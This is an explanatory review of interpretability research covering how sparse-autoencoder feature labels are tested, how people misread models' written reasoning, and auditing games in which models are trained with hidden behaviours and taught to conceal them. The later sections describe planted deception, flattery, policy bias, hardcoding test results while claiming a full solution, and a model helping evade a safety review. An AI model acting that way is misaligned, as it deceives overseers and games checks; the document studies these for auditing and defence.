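The texts that activate a feature most strongly don't show which other texts activate it. A label writer who sees only texts about coffee cannot know whether the feature also activates on something else, or whether it activates on all mentions of coffee or only some.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They give the example of a feature whose most strongly activating texts are all harmful requests. If it activates on only some harmful requests, the label "harmful requests" is too broad, and someone who used the feature as an alarm would miss the rest. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's activating examples and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose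 labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Such gaps can arise because training rewards a sparse autoencoder for describing each piece of text with few active features. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with S and another for the word "small". A full description of "small" needs both, but the autoencoder can use one fewer by making the "small" feature also represent the starting S. The general feature then doesn't activate on "small", though it still activates on other S words. Jin and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with two features, that common training methods favour this arrangement. The general feature's strongest examples would not reveal the exception.

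A label can also be too broad and too narrow at the same time. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and example texts. The feature's 45 stored examples mostly showed the English word "the". When the researchers tried almost every token in the model's vocabulary on its own, 22 activated the feature, and none of those appeared in the stored examples. They included "inthe" and the Italian *nella*, which also means "in the". "The" on its own did not activate the feature, so a label based on the stored examples would have been too broad in English and would have missed the Italian.

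To catch both kinds of error, Liu and colleagues have a language model write texts that fit the label and texts that are close in meaning but fall outside it. Coverage is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature, and rejection is the share of nearby texts that do not. They combine the two as

score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection).

With the feature for round things, the label "shapes" would have low coverage, because squares would not activate the feature. The label "round bowls" might have a coverage of 1 but a rejection of only 0.2, because round tables and round windows would also activate the feature. The label's score would be 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33, whereas the simple average would be 0.6.

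In tests on 250 features, the first labels had 87% coverage and 80% rejection, so about a fifth of the nearby texts activated a feature when its label implied that they would not. An AI agent then used the results to revise the labels, which raised coverage to 94% and rejection to 93%. The agent kept the version that did best on these tests, so the final figures probably overstate the labels' accuracy somewhat.

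### What people still check

Language models now write and score the labels, so people mostly check samples of the results. They check different things in different studies, and in several recent ones they did not check the label itself.

Tian and colleagues used human annotators to check whether their finding was due to bad test texts written by the language model rather than problems with the features. They showed the annotators 102 texts, each next to several passages that had activated a feature, without saying where the text came from. The set included 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real texts that had activated it and 16 texts written for a different feature. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83% of the real ones, a difference of about one text in 24. They rated all 16 mismatched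 texts "unrelated" or "weakly related", so they were not simply approving everything.

This is good evidence that the features were at fault, at least for the kind of feature tested. The researchers had excluded features that were rare or needed long passages to activate, which left 2,061 of an initial 10,000. In early trials, showing the language model a feature's automatic label made its texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers believe this happened because some labels were too general.

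Jin and colleagues checked the labelling procedure more directly by having three annotators repeat all of the language models' steps for 30 features. For each feature, the annotators read the activating texts, wrote their own label and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, the model that scored the labels. But the correlation between the features' scores from people and from the model averaged only 0.74, and it was 0.63 for one annotator.

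These figures seem hard to reconcile, possibly because two raters can often agree by chance, especially if both nearly always say no. A study with much lower agreement shows how to allow for chance agreement.

### Agreement and chance

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control how a language model expresses personality traits such as extraversion. They strengthened or weakened each candidate feature while the model answered questions, a technique called steering. They counted a candidate as valid if the answers stayed coherent and clearly shifted along the trait. Another language model judged 723 candidates, and three psychologists judged the same ones independently, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus.

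| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model found 103 of the 138 valid features (75%), but only 36% of the 286 features it kept were valid. A psychologist who reviewed only the features the model kept would have 60% fewer candidates to read and could remove the 183 invalid ones, but would never see the 35 valid features the model had rejected.

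The model's verdict matched the psychologists' on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70%. A model that rejected every candidate would do better on this measure, matching the psychologists on 585, or 81%, without finding a single valid feature.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two raters get beyond the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

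The model kept 39.6% of the candidates and the psychologists accepted 19.1%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.396 × 0.191 = 7.6% of candidates and both would reject 0.604 × 0.809 = 48.9%, so they would agree on 56.5% by chance. They actually agreed on 69.8%, which gives a kappa of (0.698 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a model that rejected everything would get 0.

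Before their discussion, the psychologists agreed with each other much better, with an average kappa of 0.74 in a version for more than two raters. The task was therefore clear enough for trained people to reach similar verdicts, so an unclear task does not fully explain the model's low figure.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is very high, if positive cases are rare. This matters for anyone who tests labels on ordinary text, because most features don't activate on most texts. Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 texts and each say that 30 of them (3%) will activate a feature. They agree on 960 texts, or 96%. Each rater must then have chosen 20 texts that the other didn't, so they both chose only 10. Chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31, which is no higher than the kappa for the model and the psychologists at 70% agreement.

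Rare positives probably don't explain the gap between 97.3% and 0.74, though. In the sample test that Jin and colleagues print, five of the 15 texts describe something round. If a third of all the texts were positive, chance agreement would be about 56%, and 97.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94, meaning that people and the model agreed very well about individual texts.

The correlation of 0.74 measures whether people and the model agree on which features have better or worse scores. The average scores in the study were mostly close to 0.92, so the features had little room to differ. With 15 texts per feature, one changed prediction moves a feature's score by 0.07. The annotators differed from the model on about 12 of 450 predictions, which could raise or lower the scores of up to 12 of the 30 features. The results for individual annotators fit this explanation. One matched 97.8%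 of the model's predictions and had a correlation of 0.74, while another matched 97.6% and had a correlation of 0.86. GPT-5-mini therefore looks like a reasonable substitute for these annotators when judging texts, but small differences between the scores of individual features mean little.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

A label based on activating texts describes what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" but, when strengthened, makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that was active in 88% of sentences at one end of conscientiousness and 10% at the other. Its label would lead people to expect that it controls how conscientious the model sounds, but steering with it barely changed the model's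 answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore have their agent write an account of each feature, linking its inputs to its effects. To check these accounts, two researchers with experience in the field rated 40 of them without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on whether an account was plausible enough to pass in 37 cases (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.826, so chance explains little of their agreement. The automatic tests are stronger evidence because they compare the input and output descriptions with what the feature actually does, whereas two experts can agree that an account is plausible when it is wrong.

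The researchers agreed less about how a feature's inputs and effects were related. When asked whether the two had the same meaning, different but connected meanings or no clear connection, they chose the same answer for only 70% of the features (kappa 0.576). A language model made the same classification for one of the paper's main findings, that inputs and effects differ in meaning for 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions. Because the researchers often disagreed on this classification, the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the cat example still shows why a single label can be incomplete.

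### When the coffee feature activates on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested automatic labels by checking when features activated on new texts. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label well. It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but not on some specialist terms such as "portafilter".

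Another feature, from a later layer of the model, was labelled "references to coffee", but it activated on the letters "coff", and so on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Steering supported this reading. When the researchers asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it normally wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead, which expresses the same idea without those letters. A reader could not tell from the labels alone that one of the two features tracks a drink and the other a spelling.

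The researchers found similar problems with other features. A feature labelled as exposure "to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on the exposure of a photograph, and one labelled as the word "Morocco" activated on other words containing "mor". The researchers present these as examples, not a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how often labels fail. They also leave open whether the exposure label is wrong or the feature combines several human concepts that no short label could capture.

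Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers had already advised in 2024 that people should treat automatic labels only as hypotheses. That is sensible, but a hypothesis needs a test that could prove it wrong. The test with nearby texts might miss a feature that responds to spelling, because a language model asked for texts close in meaning to coffee would probably write about tea or cocoa, not coffins. Trying every token in the vocabulary has a better chance of catching it, but can miss features that depend on context. Liu and colleagues found a feature that no token activated on its own, but that 39 tokens activated when they followed the word "Despite".

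### Scores that need no label

A high score should mean that the label helped the judge predict the feature. In October 2026, Chen showed that a simple rule that doesn't use the label can score higher than language models on some widely used test data.

Chen studied a test called fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit a feature's label. Neuronpedia stores the results of such tests for features of the language model GPT-2. The software cut the texts that activate a feature to 17 tokens, so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token, which is therefore marked. In texts that do not activate the feature, the middle token is almost never marked. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked can therefore get nearly every answer right.

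For 500 randomly chosen features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive texts and the share of negative texts that a judge gets right, so always answering no would score 0.5. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in the negative texts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880 and its lead would no longer be clear. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, still scored 0.969.

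The language models may not have used the shortcut, even though it was available. In the few texts where it gave the wrong answer, the models mostly answered correctly, though only 16 such texts per model is weak evidence. Chen also compared the scores of 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts with their scores on new texts cut at random points. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features kept a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.73). The shortcut may not account for the whole fall, because the new texts also differed in length and in the mix of examples. Chen concludes that the shortcut has not been shown to change which features score highest, but cautions that the test might have missed a partial change.

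The labels still helped. On the new texts, Chen's judge, a commercial model, scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when Chen swapped labels between features. But a score alone does not show how much of it came from the label. Chen therefore recommends that researchers report every label score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. The rules about marks do not apply to Jin and colleagues' test, because their judge saw the new texts without marks.

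## How people read a model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is in ordinary sentences, so anyone can read it without the labels they would need to understand internal features. Readers can easily take it as the model's own account of how it reached its answer.

### Why it looks like an account of the method

Reasoning text resembles the notes a person makes while working on a problem. It contains plans, doubts and second thoughts, with phrases such as "hmm" and "wait". It comes before the answer and tends to make the answer more accurate. A language model generates each word based on all the text so far, so reasoning text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

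A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without working as a person's notes would. Someone who writes "let me check" normally goes on to check, but in a model the same words may only make some continuations more likely. The model also carries out a long calculation before each word that doesn't appear in the text, so a fact or a shortcut can affect the answer without the model mentioning it. Researchers quoted in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) argue that a resemblance to human scratch work is little evidence that a model uses the text for the same purposes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that a model can reach correct answers even when its intermediate text doesn't make sense.

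### Which sentence leads to the next

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. They defined influence by deletion. The researchers pick a target sentence, remove one earlier sentence and have the model write the target again from the question and the remaining text. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, the target depended on the sentence they removed. In symbols, step c influences step t if

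M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without step c)

Here q is the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". At least one sentence must separate the two steps, because a model whose most recent sentence is removed will write it again.

The researchers applied this definition to two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. Both models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not change a sentence. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases. They checked 200 of its ratings by hand and found no mistakes.

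In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on. One stated that James was doing sprints, one repeated the numbers from the problem, and two were plans to break the problem down or look at its components. As a hint, participants also saw how the model's sentence would begin if the correct earlier sentence were missing: "So first, maybe I should find".

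A sentence about how to proceed could matter more than the sentence that contains the 60 metres. The model could also get that number from the question, and the hint shows a change of plan, not a different number.

Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 such questions each. On average they got 29% right, about two more questions in 50 than the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did frequent users of AI. Spending longer on a question did not help.

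Participants often agreed with each other and were still wrong. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only ten (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't a whole number of questions out of 25.) Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% on Qwen-3's. Their score on Qwen-3's text was below chance, so their instincts led them away from the right sentence on those questions.

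### What the deletion test leaves open

Some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable. In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20, so it depends on both facts. Participants most often chose an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many, but the correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The model had repeated the factor of four just before the target, so deleting its first mention made little difference. Deletion tests of attributions have the same weakness when either of two phrases is enough to produce a label. Repetition can't fully explain the result, though, because the number 20 also appeared elsewhere.

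Other dependencies would be almost impossible to guess from the meaning of the text. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, DeepSeek-R1 worked out a total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" That question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have gone straight on to state the total. Participants most often thought the question depended on a sentence calculating the discounted price.

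This may be partly because the researchers ran the models so that they always output the most probable next word. Suppose a model gives "Wait" a probability of 51% and "Therefore" 49%. A trivial deletion could reverse the order, and the test would record a complete change of direction. The next word would depend on the deleted text, but so slightly that a reader could understandably miss it.

Levy and colleagues argue that text cannot faithfully explain how the model reached its conclusion if readers misunderstand it in this way. Their results support the narrower claim that people cannot reliably tell which sentence causes the next. Someone who answers the question about the glasses wrongly may still understand that the model grouped them into pairs costing $8 and multiplied by eight. A simulatability test could check this by changing a price or a step and asking people to predict the new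 answer.

The problems were also easy enough that both models solved all of them. A model that can do a sum without writing anything down does not need the text to work out the answer. If a model fails a harder problem without reasoning text, at least some intermediate results probably have to pass through the text, so the written steps are more likely to matter. Readers might still misjudge which steps matter. Levy and colleagues expect their finding to hold in other fields, but they tested only arithmetic.

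### What readers find easy to follow

People do not find raw reasoning text especially clear. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text that might accompany an answer: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an after-the-fact explanation of it, and verifiably correct steps produced by a program that picked out the facts needed for the answer. Another language model wrote the summary and the explanation. The questions were about events that overlapped in time, and each came with a passage containing the relevant facts.

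The researchers recruited 100 people and showed each five examples of one kind of text. The table gives some of their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Raw reasoning | Summary | Explanation afterwards | Program's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Reasoning was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

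People rated raw reasoning last on every measure of clarity. But when the researchers trained four small models on each kind of text, three of them answered most accurately after training on raw reasoning.

The study collected only ratings, so it measured how plausible the texts were. Even its "faithfulness" questions were about whether the reasoning had gaps or contradicted the passage. Participants rated the program's steps 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion. But the program had assembled those steps from the passage, so they could not show how a language model worked.

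### When readers cannot check the answer

Palod and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of four kinds of text, tested whether explanations help people decide which answers to accept, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to engage with an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

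The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. Another model wrote these arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

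People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones. Half the answers were wrong, so their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
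| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's statistical appendix, because those in its main tables do not quite fit the acceptance rates.

These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' description of reasoning text as "persuasive but not informative". People who saw the full text accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, and many more right ones. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, and every kind of explanation reduced false trust. But none of the explanations helped much. Even in the best conditions, people misjudged about four answers in ten, compared with the five expected by chance.

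Most of the differences between conditions could also be due to chance. Two passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions were equivalent. People who saw arguments for and against made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). But each result had the lowest p-value of four comparisons, and neither meets the threshold of 0.0125 set by a standard correction for testing four.

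The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the model is right. The researchers chose answers so that half were wrong. Suppose 90% were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Their accuracy would be 0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0 = 72.1% with the full reasoning text, but only 66.2% with arguments for and against. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. Higher average accuracy can therefore come with more accepted errors, as it can when doctors follow a good model more often.

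Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. As with the program's steps, the text that people more often found helpful could not have shown them how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer, because the model that wrote the one-sided arguments had seen only the question and that answer.

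Finding the full reasoning text helpful did not help people judge the answers. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the text helpful, but accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly when they found it unhelpful. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

### What a summary leaves out

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they might find it judged 47% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 52% with a summary, 61% with the one-sided argument, 62% with the full reasoning text and 64% with arguments for and against. The summary was therefore the least useful explanation for these unsure readers. But people who said they knew the solution did well with a summary, judging 79% of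 the answers correctly and showing the lowest false trust of any group, at 21%.

An example in the paper suggests why. The problem is to evaluate an integral, and the full reasoning text works through it line by line. The summary names the method but replaces the working with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". The answer was right, but a summary of a wrong calculation could read the same. A reader who knows the solution can compare it with the result, but someone who only half remembers the method will recognise it, find it sensible, and be unable to check the missing working for mistakes.

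The study did not test this explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest only that a short account of the reasoning makes unsure readers more likely to accept a wrong answer. They give no confidence intervals for these smaller groups, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

Readers who see both sides can compare their strength. This helps because the researchers instructed a model to explain why each answer was correct, whether it was or not, so a plausible argument alone was no evidence that the answer was right. For the integral, the case against mainly listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, and did not identify any in the answer itself. If the answer had been wrong, the case against might have included the real mistake.

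A model can also write convincing objections to a right answer. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full reasoning text, although this difference was not statistically clear. Arguments can influence readers even on matters they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that people changed their ratings of common-sense answers after reading a language model's arguments for the answers, against them or both.

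### Why it is still worth reading

According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a condensed version of a model's reasoning instead of the actual text. Condensing the text can introduce further differences between the written account and what the model did. Without the full text, outsiders also cannot repeat the deletion test, and Levy and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their findings apply to Claude or ChatGPT. The public therefore depends largely on developers to find out how faithful the full text is. In 2025, researchers including some at Anthropic reported that models do not always state what influenced their answers. In 2026, Palod and colleagues still wrote that language models' reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful.

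A reader can check whether a model's answer follows from its written steps even if those steps don't faithfully describe how the model reached the answer, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that people can do this well on short problems. They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation, in some of the texts.

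With plain step-by-step text, participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct texts. When the text began with an explicit plan, they located 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct texts. Yet slightly more people preferred the format with the plan (26%) than plain steps (22%), so a designer who relied on users' preferences could choose the less useful format.

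These percentages come from at most 50 judgements per format, and the texts averaged only about four steps. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats, and neither was plain steps or the plan, so the formats were not all tested the same way. The problems were also much easier than the entrance-exam questions, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Readers who can do the arithmetic can find a wrong sum, but high-school graduates often cannot tell whether a step in advanced physics is valid.

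Participants in the same study often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. For plain text, their agreement was 0.30 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Lim and colleagues used different problems for the two tasks, but the results suggest that people can find a mistake in an argument without clearly understanding how its parts fit together.

Reasoning text can also provide leads. If a model writes that it will guess a figure it could not find, a user has good reason to check that figure, even if the text omits other influences on the answer. Investigators who read AI agents' messages after an incident look for similar clues. Finding no clues is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because the model may not have written down what mattered.

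## How investigators explain behaviour before and after release

Investigators can rarely check their explanation of a model's behaviour against a known answer. To test how good such explanations are, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to discover it. The investigators know that the model has a hidden behaviour but not what it is, and the researchers can check their answer.

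### Looking for a planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind with people in March 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from whatever grades its answers, even when a high score did not mean a good answer, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective used auditing tools to search for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it.

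Four teams are too few to show how often people would succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The researchers also could not repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, as an earlier project had done with the model from 2025. Their results compare tools used by that agent and do not measure how well people investigate.

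A research team trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, the team trained some versions on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

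At first, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers collected these confessions, had another language model rewrite them without the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stronger form of this secrecy training also trained the models not to give the original confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two kinds of secrecy training gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

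The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool, so each tool's overall success rate comes from 896 investigations (16 for each of the 56 targets).

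### Prompting tools and activation tools

Some of the tools only change how the investigator prompts the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when prompted in these unusual ways.

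Other tools work on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder lists the active internal features with their labels. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering can push the model towards honesty. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to a model that deceives its testers, which is a good reason to want such tools.

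In AuditBench, however, the best tools only prompted the model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Prompting | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Prompting | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Prompting | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
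| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | Prompting | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The five activation tools helped most with models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty pulled that average down, doing about 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. But investigators using text completion with a helper model found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of the same models. With the tougher secrecy training, the activation tools did worse on average than chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

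Text completion succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may write something similar when given a document to continue. A behaviour that emerged by accident in ordinary training would probably not come from such documents. For models that were trained on conversations and then given the tougher secrecy training, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models most resembles the future systems investigators will have to examine.

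The scoring is also generous, since one correct guess out of ten counts as success. The score does not show whether the agent could have picked out the correct guess, or how often the agent would report a hidden quirk in a model without one. Some guesses that counted as wrong may also have been true, because the researchers did not remove the quirks that Llama already had.

### Clues that the investigator missed

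A tool can provide a good clue without improving the investigation, but tools did help with one group of models. These models gave sceptical answers about regulation when users asked about specific AI laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 investigations of an easier version. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because it saw features related to AI governance and questioned the model about policy until the bias appeared. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14.

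In another case, the agent had a similar clue but did not use it. The model's hidden behaviour was to write the expected test results directly into its code when a programming problem was impossible, and to present this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but did not check how the model handled test cases.

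Some tools distracted the agent from better ideas. With the Petri conversations, it found the tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found the models' strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. After reading the Petri summaries, the agent questioned the target roughly a third as often, and half of these investigations pursued suspicions from the summaries. Steering models towards honesty created false leads by making them admit to faults they did not have.

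People may not make the same mistakes as Claude Haiku, although the data scientists who had accurate charts also missed most of the faults planted in their data.

### Predicting what would change an answer

When a behaviour arises naturally, investigators have no planted cause to check an explanation against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when someone edits the prompt.

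One of their examples is a mistake by Gemma, a language model from Google. A user's program contained a function that calculates

result = floor(random × max) + min

where random is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

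Gemma may have made the error because it relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the sum. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. When the researchers' system renamed the two values "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. The error returned with other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower".

The researchers automated this kind of investigation. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads a target model's answers to real users' prompts and picks out something unexpected. It then tests five to 15 edits and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. Another model checks whether the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one case, a model had helped an employee evade a safety review, and the investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and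 bold".

From these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues make claims such as "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. For example, renaming the values cut Gemma's error rate from 87% to 3%, so that claim is true. With 30 answers per prompt, chance can shift a rate by ten points or more, and leaving out changes between the two limits excludes most results that chance could explain. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits worth testing.

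The researchers then used the claims to test three tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. This is a simulatability test in which an AI model replaces the human recipient. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. The overall result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and with a version whose instructions another model had tried overnight to improve.

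The tools improved some predictions and worsened others, with no net gain. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but did not state that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. The predictor still had to guess the cause, which it could already do from the conversation.

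These tools had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they produce activations that seem unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, its activations may represent the word's meaning even though nobody has mentioned it. But the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name "max", so it doesn't stand out to an investigator. Success in auditing games is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain a released model's behaviour.

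Someone who can query the model does not need to predict the effect of an edit, since they can make the edit and see the result, as the bank could for its refused applicant. Tools that read activations matter more for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions about edits as a bad sign for the harder ones. Their test excluded tools that alter activations, because using one comes close to running the experiment.

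The written explanations need as much caution as the tools. Karvonen and colleagues find them "often compelling" but expect many to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers. They also trained models to write such explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often false. The models also did not seem to have special knowledge of themselves. When two models were trained on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

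### What engineers learn after release

In every test described so far, someone has to choose the prompts, but users will send a released model inputs that the testers didn't choose. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who run models in products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial services. They found that running a model after release depends heavily on people who review results, discuss them with colleagues and respond to faults, although they had expected it to need less human work than building the model.

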